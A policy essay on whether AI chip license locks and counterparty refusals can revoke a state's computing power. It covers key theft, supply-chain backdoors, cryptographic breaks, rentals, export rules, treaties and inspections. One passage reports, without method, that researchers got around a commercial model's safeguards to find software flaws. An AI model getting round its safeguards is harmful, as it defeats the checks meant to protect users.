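Petrie suggested in 2024 that several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, should sign each license. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need six keys, but six regulators would also have to respond before any customer could renew. A large data center might need thousands of signatures a second, so the regulators would have to keep their keys in almost constant use and could not simply lock them in a vault.

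Petrie recommends keeping encrypted copies of the license-signing key in several places, because someone who destroyed every copy would leave all the chips permanently without licenses. But each copy must also be protected from theft. Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided equally among 20 keys, stealing one key would free at most 50,000. This protection would be much weaker if the authority kept all 20 keys in the same system.

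The authority would have no good way to recover from the theft of the private key. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update with a new public key, but only compliant customers would install it. The authority might not know about the theft, because it could not see whether chips in a sealed building had stopped when their licenses ran out.

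A state that stole the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could sign firmware without the license check, and the chips would accept it as genuine. According to Petrie, a state could get the same result by persuading an employee to sign a modified version or hide a way around the check. Neither method would remove a lock built into the circuits.

A flaw in the lock's design could be just as useful to a state as a stolen key. Petrie's thousands of blocks give little protection against such a flaw, because identical blocks would all share it. Petrie considers the risk of a program that uses only those parts of the chip that no block controls. If such a program were possible, a state could run it on every chip without altering any of them. Petrie proposes checking the layout to make sure that several blocks control every path. Using several kinds of block would also make it less likely that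 one mistake disabled the whole lock.

Mathematical proof can help with mistakes in logic. El-Hadedy's proof about a gate that releases only approved jobs shows this is practical for a small circuit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a separate security processor inside a protective enclosure. It warns that physical defenses are much harder to verify by proof and may not be enough for high-stakes agreements.

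O'Gara and colleagues argue that the rapid turnover of AI chips offers some protection. If each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start over about every two years. But this only works against attackers who keep buying new chips. A state that the authority has cut off keeps its old ones, and can exploit any flaw it has found for as long as those chips last. It would, however, fall further behind countries with newer hardware.

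Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states. Someone who designs part of a chip or works at the factory could add a hidden way around the lock, which would then be in every chip in the production run. Bellemare cites a warning that a single malicious employee could compromise a component used in many products. Petrie notes that security blocks are easier to add because modern chips already include many circuit designs from outside suppliers. Relying on these suppliers also gives a state more companies in which to look for a collaborator.

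Petrie's defense is to audit the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips. Suppose somebody altered only a fraction $q$ of the chips. The chance of including at least one of them in a random sample of $s$ is

$$1 - (1 - q)^s$$

If 1% of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would still have to recognize the change. On an H100, they would be looking for a few extra or missing connections among 80 billion transistors, and O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford, concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

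A state would still find it difficult to compromise a factory. It would need access to the right company before production began, perhaps years before any dispute, and would then need to receive chips from the affected run. These obstacles make the attack less likely, but they do not give the authority a remedy if it happens.

### What a stolen device key gives a state

A state may be able to extract the device key from a chip in its possession. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses work from 2025 in which researchers with physical access to commercial processors extracted secrets, including attestation keys. With a device key, the state could sign false statements about a chip's identity or firmware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that it could also copy the key to a chip in another country and use that chip to answer location checks.

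The device key would not unlock a chip whose license check stores only the authority's public key, because the check tests whether the authority signed the license and a device key cannot produce that signature. The 2025 extractions are therefore good evidence against trusting a chip's reports about itself while an adversary has it, but they do not show that anyone could forge an operating license.

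A state that stole the device key of an approved customer's chip might still obtain licenses by deception. If the authority relies on attestations to ration licenses by chip, the state might pass off its own requests as coming from the customer's chip. But if the authority limited each chip to the licenses one chip could use, the state and the customer would compete for the same licenses, and the customer would probably notice.

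Petrie's alternative blocks that share a secret with the authority are more exposed. If a state read out a block's secret, it could make its own licenses for that block. Petrie would give each block a different secret, so that reading one would not unlock the others. But he would store the secrets in antifuses, a kind of memory that can be written only once, and Bellemare warns that fuses and similar memory are vulnerable to imaging. The authority would also need a copy of every secret, and a thief who stole them all could make licenses for every such block.

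### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Petrie included those alternative blocks partly because somebody might find a weakness in the mathematics of digital signatures. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing its unreleased AI models, had discovered flaws in certain algorithms that help secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Those newer standards are meant to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics.

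Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes both statements. Petrie's main block uses an elliptic-curve signature, so Prince's advice covers it, but the advice was precautionary and he did not identify a flaw in that signature scheme. These announcements don't show that anyone can forge an operating license, and the weaknesses might not involve signatures.

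They do show the danger of permanently fixing one algorithm in a chip. If someone learned to forge signatures under that algorithm, a state could make valid licenses for every chip that relied on it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as the real measure of readiness. Most organizations can change algorithms with a software update, but a public key built into a circuit can't be changed, and neither can the algorithm that uses it. Ansari notes that when an algorithm in hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. An uncooperative state would have no reason to replace its chips.

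Making the algorithm replaceable would help, but the authority could insist on a fix only while the state still wanted licenses, as with flaws in firmware. An update mechanism would also give attackers another part of the lock to target, which is why Petrie put the key in the circuit.

An uncooperative state's own laboratories might also find such a weakness first and keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs."

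Petrie's answer is to use several algorithms on the same chip, some of them resistant to quantum computers. How well that works depends on how many blocks use each algorithm, which he does not specify. Suppose that an attacker must get past half of 10,000 blocks and can break the algorithm used by 4,000 of them. The attacker would still have to get past another 1,000 by physical work. At a minute each, that would take almost 17 hours per chip, or 347 days for 10,000 chips on 20 benches. If 5,000 or more blocks used the broken algorithm, the attacker could run the chip without touching it. Blocks that use no public-key mathematics would survive such a break, but unlike the others, they store secrets that a laboratory could extract.

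The discovery came before any manufacturer had disclosed a licensed AI chip, so designers who start now can use post-quantum signatures. Petrie would need to recalculate the size of his blocks, which he estimated for an elliptic-curve circuit.

### A test that could settle the dispute

Nobody has publicly shown a prototype of Petrie's security blocks, so there has been no public attempt to break one. In 2024 Petrie recommended that researchers independent of chip manufacturers try to break the firmware design, and that a bounty program pay people who privately reported flaws. He suggested DARPA, the US military's research agency, as a possible organizer. Governments could reward manufacturers by relaxing export controls on chips in which testers found no serious flaw.

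A bounty alone would not be enough to test the lock against a state, because testers would also need hundreds of finished chips, the complete design, a laboratory as capable as a state's, and permission to destroy the chips. If chip designers will not cooperate, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that El-Hadedy used. Tests on FPGAs could reveal mistakes in the logic, but little about how hard it is to alter the circuits of a real AI chip.

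Freeing one chip would not settle much, since supporters of licensing already accept that a laboratory might do it. The testers should measure how long the hundredth chip takes and how many chips still work properly afterwards. An authority could compare the result with the delay it needs. If it wants to stop a state from freeing more than $M$ chips in $D$ days, each chip must take at least

$$h = \frac{24bD}{M}$$

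hours. Against a state with 200 benches, keeping the number below 10,000 for a year would require about 175 hours of work per chip. If experienced testers needed only ten hours, the same state could free about 175,000 chips in that year.

If the testers found a shortcut that worked on every chip, that would be enough to reject the design. Not finding one would be weaker evidence that the design is secure, because a state could try for longer and might know mathematics that the testers did not. The authority would also have to let another team try to steal its signing keys, because the lock would be useless if the state could sign its own licenses.

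## The case that revocation works only through other parties

A state that breaks a license lock can use its chips again, but it cannot force foreign companies to rent its data centers, send it their models or repair its servers. A more modest view of revocation relies on this limit. The authority tells everyone who deals with the chips' holder to stop and leaves the chips themselves alone, so the state loses only what it needed from those parties.

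Some equipment depends so heavily on another party that it stops working if that party refuses service. A Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, so SpaceX can cut one off without touching it. An AI chip needs electricity, cooling and people to run jobs on it, and a state can supply all of these itself.

### How a counterparty checks a chip

Suppose a developer has agreed to let a foreign data center run its model, provided that the chips there are in good standing. Before it sends anything, the developer's server checks each chip:

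1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip writes a report containing the challenge, its own identity and a fingerprint of its firmware (a short number that changes if the firmware does). It signs the report with its device key.
3. The chip sends back the report, the signature and a certificate, in which the manufacturer has signed the chip's public key.
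4. The server verifies the manufacturer's signature on the certificate. It then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the chip's signature on the report.
5. The server confirms that the report contains the right challenge and that the firmware is a version it accepts.
6. The server looks up the chip's public key on the revocation list.
7. If everything passes, the developer goes ahead. If anything fails, it refuses.

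The certificate shows that the key belongs to a real chip and not to a program imitating one. The challenge stops the data center from replaying a report that the chip signed before somebody changed its firmware. But a revoked chip still passes both checks. Only the lookup in step 6 detects the revocation, so a server that skips the lookup will accept the chip. The procedure also assumes that the state has not extracted the device key of an unrevoked chip, which would let it sign a false report.

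If the server downloads a fresh list every $d$ days and lets an approved session run for $h$ days before checking again, a revoked chip can keep communicating with the server for up to $d + h$ days. With daily downloads and week-long sessions, that is eight days. The developer can shorten both intervals without much trouble, because the server is already online and no courier has to reach a sealed building.

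The harder problem is getting counterparties to check at all. A customer who has found cheap computing time has no obvious reason to ask whether the chips have been revoked. Governments would probably have to require the check by law, and the law would bind only companies within their jurisdiction.

### What a self-sufficient state would lose

The table lists what counterparties could refuse a state that runs its own models, for its own ministries and citizens, on chips it has isolated from foreign networks.

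| What counterparties could withhold | Who would refuse | What this state would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Business from abroad | Foreign cloud customers | Income it was not earning anyway |
| Keys to encrypted model weights | Foreign developers | Models it has not yet received |
| Links to clusters abroad | Foreign data centers | Nothing, since it trains at home |
| Firmware updates | The chip's manufacturer | Bug fixes and support for newer software |
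| Repairs and spare parts | The makers of the chips and servers | A growing share of its chips |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A developer could send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a chip that passes the check. To keep the data center's staff from copying the key on the way, the chip would create a temporary key pair and put the public key in its signed report. The developer would encrypt the decryption key with that public key, so that only the chip could read it.

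Withholding the key works well before delivery, but adding the chip to a revocation list afterwards does not take the key back. The developer could require the chip to erase the key every night and request it again, but a mechanism inside the chip would have to enforce the erasure, and the state could attack that mechanism just as it would attack a license lock. A state with good models of its own could also do without the foreign ones.

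Losing firmware updates would harm the state slowly, if at all. The chips would keep running the last version installed, and a security flaw matters less in a building that no outsider can reach. New AI software might eventually stop working with the old firmware, and the state's engineers would then have to adapt one or the other.

Repairs are a real dependence. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the chips fails each year and the state can neither fix nor replace them, then out of $N$ chips it still has

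$$N(1 - \lambda)^t$$

after $t$ years. At an illustrative failure rate of 5%, a state that started with 100,000 chips would have about 77,000 after five years, and at 10% it would have about 59,000. It could do better than this by taking parts from dead servers to mend others. So a ban on repairs wears a state down over years, which may be useful to an authority but is a long way from switching the chips off.

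The United States has been cautious about using repairs in this way. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS said that companies headquartered in China need an export license for advanced chips even when the company receiving them is in another country. But the guidance did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using or servicing chips, at least "until further notice," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

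The table omits the next generation of chips, the most valuable thing a supplier could refuse, because a government can block their sale with an ordinary export ban and needs no attestation to do it. Attestation also adds little for repairs, since the manufacturer usually knows who the customer is. It helps when a counterparty can't tell whose chips it is dealing with, for example when a reseller offers computing time from a data center it doesn't name.

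Refusal by every foreign counterparty would therefore change little for the state in this example in the first weeks. It would matter far more to a state whose companies sell computing abroad or do their largest training runs on machines they don't own.

### Renting chips instead of selling them

An authority could put a state in that more dependent position from the start. In RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that American companies keep the chips and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. The provider could then revoke access just by closing the account. Egan and Heim point out that it can do this at any stage, and that every renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas a customer who buys chips returns for new ones only every three or four years. They add that American cloud companies would earn money from the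 rentals, in addition to what chipmakers earn from selling them the chips.

A state that rents computing never has the chips, so its laboratories can't take them apart, which is a risk with every license lock. Renting also doesn't require anyone to build a new circuit. For computing that a state is willing to rent, cutting off access is clearly a stronger method of revocation than a license lock.

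The hardware has to be somewhere the state can't seize it. An American company that built its rental data center inside the state's borders would legally own the chips, but after a break in relations the state could send in the police and take them, and the chips would have no lock.

The state also has to be willing to rent. Egan and Heim see an advantage in providers being able to check who their customers are and watch for links to the Chinese military. A government will see this monitoring as a reason to keep its most sensitive work at home. Rented chips are therefore likely to run mostly commercial work, so closing the accounts would hurt the state's companies more than its army.

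A renter can also take its results away. Suppose a company has trained a model with a trillion weights and stores each in eight bits. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, copying the weights home takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800$$

seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. When the provider closes the account, the company loses the use of the chips but keeps the model, if it was sensible enough to make a copy. It then needs other chips to run it on. An authority that waits until a worrying model is finished has probably waited too long.

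American policy has since moved away from the proposal on both sales and rentals. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against sales of NVIDIA's H200 and less advanced chips to China with case-by-case review. Buyers must screen their remote users, but this condition holds only as long as the buyers cooperate. Ten months later, the government restricted rentals.

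### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before BIS released an interim rule in mid-November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not legally buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The 2026 rule was intended to narrow this gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

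The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies when a data center later starts using its chips this way, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

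"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 carries out about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758$$

The H100s are less than 1% of what a leading developer uses for training. Data centers that work as a single system count together, so a Chinese developer could not avoid the rule by spreading one training run over a dozen linked sites. It might still rent from many small, unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training but good enough for answering users' questions.

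BIS also now requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion." *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports two exemptions. Exporters can ship chips to these countries without a license if the receiving company is headquartered in the United States and they file monthly reports, and the limits on remote access do not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements.

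A data center that was already serving Chinese customers above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If it carries on without one, it will "face future export restrictions," but the rule does not directly stop the service. The threat is serious for an operator in Malaysia that hopes to buy the next generation of chips, but weak for one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so there may be lawsuits.

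Revocation here works almost entirely through counterparties. The Chinese company loses its rented chips because another party wants to stay on good terms with Washington. The rule does not cover chips already in China and gives BIS no new way to stop them.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Five months earlier, the US government had shown how quickly a provider can end access. The AI company Anthropic released two models on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners working on cyberdefense. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

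The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect "a global kill switch." Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models remained available.

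The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Anthropic said it considered this minor, but it complied. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on July 1, and that some American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on June 26. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change. For most users, the interruption lasted almost three weeks.

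The order worked within hours, without any lock on a customer's equipment, because the weights had never left the provider's servers. No license with an allowance of several days could work that fast. But the order worked on a company that was under American law and chose to obey. It would not have affected a foreign ministry running its own model on its own chips.

The episode also illustrates a weakness of relying on counterparties, which is that they must be able to tell whom to refuse. Anthropic could not, so it refused people the government did not want to cut off. Attestation would not have helped, because the order depended on people's nationality, not on the standing of chips.

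The other weakness is that customers may be able to use another supplier. When Anthropic tested the Amazon findings, several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. At least for this task, withholding Fable denied customers very little. A supplier's refusal puts pressure on a state only if the other possible suppliers also refuse.

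It is also unclear whether American law lets the government do this. The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on export control law, and he finds that authority plausible, but he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an "export." Lawfare reported that a startup, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order ten days after it was issued. The November rule on chips avoids some of this difficulty because it requires a license for the hardware instead of for its remote use.

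Allies also noticed the order. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis argues that it was not a deliberate kill switch aimed at Europe. The facts support him, since the order applied to every foreign national and soon to Americans too. Even so, a government whose ministries lost a service overnight might reasonably decide to depend on it less.

### Several governments and a shared rulebook

Under a treaty, governments could act as counterparties to one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes such an arrangement, known as FlexHEG. Each chip's enclosure contains a separate security processor, called the guarantee processor, which monitors how the chip is used and checks this against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. Experts from every party could audit the processor's design, which matters because no government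 would accept a rival's secret circuit in its data centers.

The proposal allows for two kinds of agreement. In one, the guarantee processor produces signed evidence of what the chip has done, and the other governments decide how to respond. In the other, the processor itself enforces the rules by blocking work that breaks them, and the governments change the rules by signing an update.

The first kind depends entirely on other parties. The second puts a lock inside the state's data center, and that lock has the same weaknesses as any other. The state can also keep the old rules by refusing to load the update. To prevent this, the designers would have to make the rules expire, which amounts to offline licensing run by a committee instead of a single authority.

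How the committee votes decides who has the power to revoke. If $n$ governments hold keys and a renewal needs $k$ signatures, then the number that must refuse in order to block it is

$$n - k + 1$$

If renewal requires signatures from three of five governments, stopping a state's chips takes three refusals. The state will sign for itself, so it needs only two other signatures to keep its chips running. If renewal requires all five signatures, any one government can stop the chips, but the uncooperative state could respond to a refusal by blocking everyone else's renewals.

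A treaty could deal with the last problem by excluding a state's signature from decisions about its own chips and deciding each country's renewals separately. Even then, a government will be readier to accept locked chips if no single rival can turn them off, but each additional consent required makes them harder to turn off. A threshold that reassures China that the United States can't turn off its chips alone might also let China and a couple of partners keep one another's chips running.

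### What inspectors can find

The enclosure only has to show reliably that somebody has opened it, even if it cannot keep a state out. A manufacturer could seal it with a material that sets in a random pattern, photograph the pattern, and give the picture to the inspectors. Someone who cut the enclosure open would have to reproduce the pattern to hide the damage. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their enclosures with the pictures. They would also have to count the chips, because a state could otherwise move some to an undeclared site.

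The earlier formula for random samples gives the chance $p$ that a visit finds at least one altered chip. If visits come every $T$ days and the state begins altering chips just after one of them, the average time until inspectors find out is

$$\frac{T}{p}$$

days. Take a state with 100,000 chips and an inspection of 300 of them every 90 days. If the state has altered 1,000 chips, each visit has about a 95% chance of catching it, and the average delay is 95 days. If it has altered only 100, the chance falls to 26% and the delay rises to almost a year. But 100 free chips are of little use for training a leading model. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip they look at, which is optimistic.

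Tamper evidence suits a treaty whose members want to stay in it, even if a national laboratory could defeat the chips' security. Each member can see that the others are following the rules and knows that large-scale cheating would probably come out within months.

If a party then expels the inspectors, only the difficulty of opening the enclosures protects the chips, and the whole dispute over breaking the lock applies again.

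The other parties do learn that something has happened, and on what day. When North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency knew at once. North Korea ordered out the agency's inspectors at the end of that month and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The monitoring system gave a clear warning but did not stop the program.

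Expelling the inspectors could still trigger consequences the parties had agreed on beforehand. The other parties might stop signing the state's renewals, halt chip deliveries and repairs, close its accounts for rented computing, and release themselves from their own treaty limits. If the chips needed renewals and the enclosures held for a few months, the state would be short of computing power when it faced these measures, but if the enclosures gave way in a few weeks, it would have most of its chips running. A well-prepared state would expel the inspectors only after learning to open the enclosures, perhaps by practicing on chips it had reported as broken.

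### Measuring a state's dependence

How much a state depends on counterparties is an empirical question, and people tend to argue about it with very few numbers. A first estimate needs only two. If a state's organizations do an amount of work $O$ on chips that they hold and an amount $R$ on chips that they rent abroad, a refusal by every foreign provider immediately removes

$$\frac{R}{O + R}$$

of the total. A state with 700,000 chips at home and the use of 300,000 similar ones abroad would lose 30%. The loss might be worse than it sounds if the rented chips were doing the largest training runs, or milder if they were only serving foreign users.

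The November rule may produce some of the missing figures for China. Data centers that apply for licenses will presumably have to tell BIS how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies. BIS does not have to publish the numbers, but even a total for each country would be more than outsiders have now.

The February 17, 2027 deadline will also allow a rough experiment. Researchers could note beforehand which Chinese developers rely heavily on rented chips abroad and which mostly use their own, then compare how often the two groups release models and how good those models are. A gap that opened after the deadline would be evidence that foreign data centers matter. If no gap opened, the result would be harder to interpret, because BIS might have granted many licenses, and developers might have replaced the lost capacity with smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

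The dependence is also likely to shrink. According to Just Security, the Chinese developer DeepSeek depends on American chips for training but is adapting its models to run on Chinese ones. Beijing has told data center operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) concludes that chip sales are unlikely to create a lasting dependence. An estimate of the dependence made in 2026 may therefore be too high by 2028, and a threat to refuse service could speed up the decline.

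Failure rates from large data centers, along with records of which faults the operators' own staff could fix, would help show how much a ban on repairs would achieve. For stronger evidence, an operator in a friendly country could run several thousand chips for a year without updates, spare parts or advice from the manufacturer, and report how many still worked at the end. If nearly all did, an authority could expect little from such a ban. If a fifth had failed, it could plan on a slow decline in working chips, though a state with better engineers and more dead servers to strip for parts would keep its chips running longer.

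## The case against building a power to disable exported chips

A license lock designed for use against an uncooperative state would also be in the chips of customers the authority never expects to cut off, such as allied governments, universities and cloud companies. Opponents object that these customers would face a new risk every day, while the authority might use the lock against a state once or never. Most of the case against the lock would apply even if nobody could break it.

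### The risk to customers who follow the rules

In its August 2025 statement, NVIDIA pointed out that its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centers. It called a built-in kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Security engineers normally layer safeguards so that no single weakness can shut a system down. A kill switch would be such a weakness, and the owner couldn't remove it from the hardware. NVIDIA compared it to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale.

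NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government planned to keep copies of the keys so it could read users' messages. Researchers found flaws, users distrusted the device, and the government gave up. But the best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. That looks more like a state disabling the revocation control on chips it holds than a criminal attacking a customer, so the example only partly supports NVIDIA's warning about hackers.

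Some of NVIDIA's objections apply to a hidden off command but not to a renewable license. The company attacked controls that work "without user knowledge and consent," whereas every customer would know about a license that needed renewing. A licensing law could also cover data center chips and exempt hospital scanners. Disclosure does not remove the single point of failure, however, which under offline licensing is the authority's license-signing key and the computers that use it.

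### If someone steals or destroys the signing keys

Offline licensing needs a steady supply of signatures. If the supply fails, an ally's chips run down exactly as a sanctioned state's would. Suppose that each license lasts $L$ days, customers hold no spares, and their renewals are spread evenly over time. After $t$ days without new signatures, the share of chips that have stopped is

$$\frac{t}{L}$$

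until it reaches 1. With Petrie's sample license of 6.8 days, about 15% of the chips would stop on the first day and all of them within a week. One spare license per chip would delay the first stoppage by 6.8 days.

Stealing the key wouldn't be enough to cause this. A thief with a copy can issue extra licenses, which helps the holder of a locked chip and harms nobody who follows the rules. To stop chips, the thief must also deprive the authority of its own copies, perhaps by erasing them and demanding a ransom.

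Petrie's firmware design would be open to a more direct attack, because its chips require each new license to have a higher number than the last. A thief with the key could sign a license with the highest possible number and almost no running time. A chip that used it would then reject every genuine license. The thief would have to get the file onto the chip, which would be easier if customers' machines fetched licenses automatically. A designer could block the attack by making chips reject large jumps in the numbering.

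Splitting the signing authority among several regulators, as Petrie suggests, makes theft harder but can make sabotage easier. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief has to steal six keys, while a saboteur can stop every renewal by disabling four regulators. If the rule required eight signatures, disabling two would be enough. A simple majority makes the attacks equally hard, since each must compromise five regulators. Making both attacks harder requires adding regulators.

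Backups protect a key against destruction but give thieves more copies to steal. If an attack has a 10% chance of destroying each of five copies, and the copies are independent, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. But if each copy also has a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 5%. Copies held by one organization are seldom independent, because the same administrator may be able to reach all of them. Backups also don't help if an attacker disables the computers that issue licenses. The authority would then have to rebuild its service before its customers' allowances ran out.

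Petrie's separate keys for separate batches would limit the damage from a lost key as well as from a stolen one. But a customer that had received a whole batch could still lose an entire data center. With 20 keys, the manufacturer could mix the batches so that each customer lost only 5% of its chips, but a training run using thousands of chips together would still have to halt and restart without the lost ones.

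Whether the loss is permanent depends on where the lock is. With a firmware lock, compliant customers would willingly install an update containing a new public key. In Petrie's embedded design, nobody can replace the public key, so an ally's chips would never run again if the authority lost every copy of the matching private key. Hardening the lock against an uncooperative state therefore makes an accident worse for everyone else. A second public key, with its private half kept in a vault for emergencies, would ease the problem but give thieves another key to steal.

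### What an importing state gives up

An operating license would let a supplier disable chips that the customer has already paid for and built its services on, whereas an export ban only lets it refuse further shipments. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the CNAS and RAND proposals on these grounds two months after they appeared. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI* (2024) argued that American policymakers would be outraged if another government put such controls in products used in the United States. They were already worried about the Chinese-owned app TikTok, Chinese drones, and the possibility of China remotely disabling cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded to the concern about cars with a rule against Chinese communications hardware and driving software in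 them.

Castro gave the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 chips and then resells them to a Chinese firm. The United States could make the chips useless by refusing further licenses. An Indian government might worry more about American officials getting the facts wrong, because it would have a few days to persuade them before an innocent company's data center stopped.

Castro found another of RAND's ideas, called "fixed set," much less controversial. It would restrict a chip to communicating with a pre-approved group of other chips, or limit how fast it could communicate outside that group, so that buyers could not combine small purchases into a supercomputer. It requires no renewal, so the customer has no shutdown to fear, but the authority also has nothing to revoke.

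The comparison with foreign cars and cranes shows that Washington would find revocable chips hard to defend to its allies. Whether those allies would refuse to buy them depends on what else they can get. Suppose that a buyer can choose between a revocable chip and an alternative that nobody can revoke, at the same price. The alternative is worth a fraction $a$ as much, and the buyer puts the chance of losing the revocable chip soon after delivery at $q$. Buying the revocable chip makes sense only if

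$$1 - q > a$$

The buyer will accept up to a 40% chance of losing the chip if the alternative is 60% as good, but only a 10% chance if it is 90% as good. Real buyers would tolerate less risk than this because they would also consider the harm from an interruption.

A government that expects a serious dispute with the authority has the highest $q$, so it will be the first to refuse the chips. The locks would then end up mostly in friendly states' data centers, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants revocation to restrain hostile states. The problem matters less if the hostile state can't find a good substitute, since it then goes without advanced chips, much as it would under an export ban. If it can find one, the authority loses both the sale and its leverage over the buyer.

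### The H20 dispute

China's reaction to NVIDIA's H20 is the closest thing to a test of how buyers respond. The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits.

American proposals to track chips came first. Senator Tom Cotton and other lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* described a proposal from around the same time that went further, combining location checks with "boot restrictions," which limit whether a chip may start up. Beijing therefore had some reason to wonder what future chips would contain, even if it had no evidence about the H20.

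That summer the United States lifted its restrictions on selling the H20 to China. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the concern was possible "tracking and positioning" functions. NVIDIA denied that any backdoor existed. Its August statement, published in English and Chinese about a week after the summons, also urged American policymakers not to require such features.

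Despite the denial, Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against adding tracking features, Vietnam Star reported. By the time the company announced its monitoring software in December 2025, they had stopped Chinese technology companies from buying NVIDIA hardware after national security reviews, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA Stock*. The United States allowed sales of the faster H200 in January 2026, but by December NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Less advanced chips had still brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

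China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the dispute, so the episode doesn't prove that suspicion of a kill switch caused NVIDIA to lose the Chinese market. In March 2024, fourteen months before Cotton introduced the bill, Castro wrote that China was "quickly pivoting to develop its own supply." The timing of the summons doesn't help separate the two causes, because a regulator would act when foreign chips were about to arrive whether it was worried about backdoors or wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers from renewed competition.

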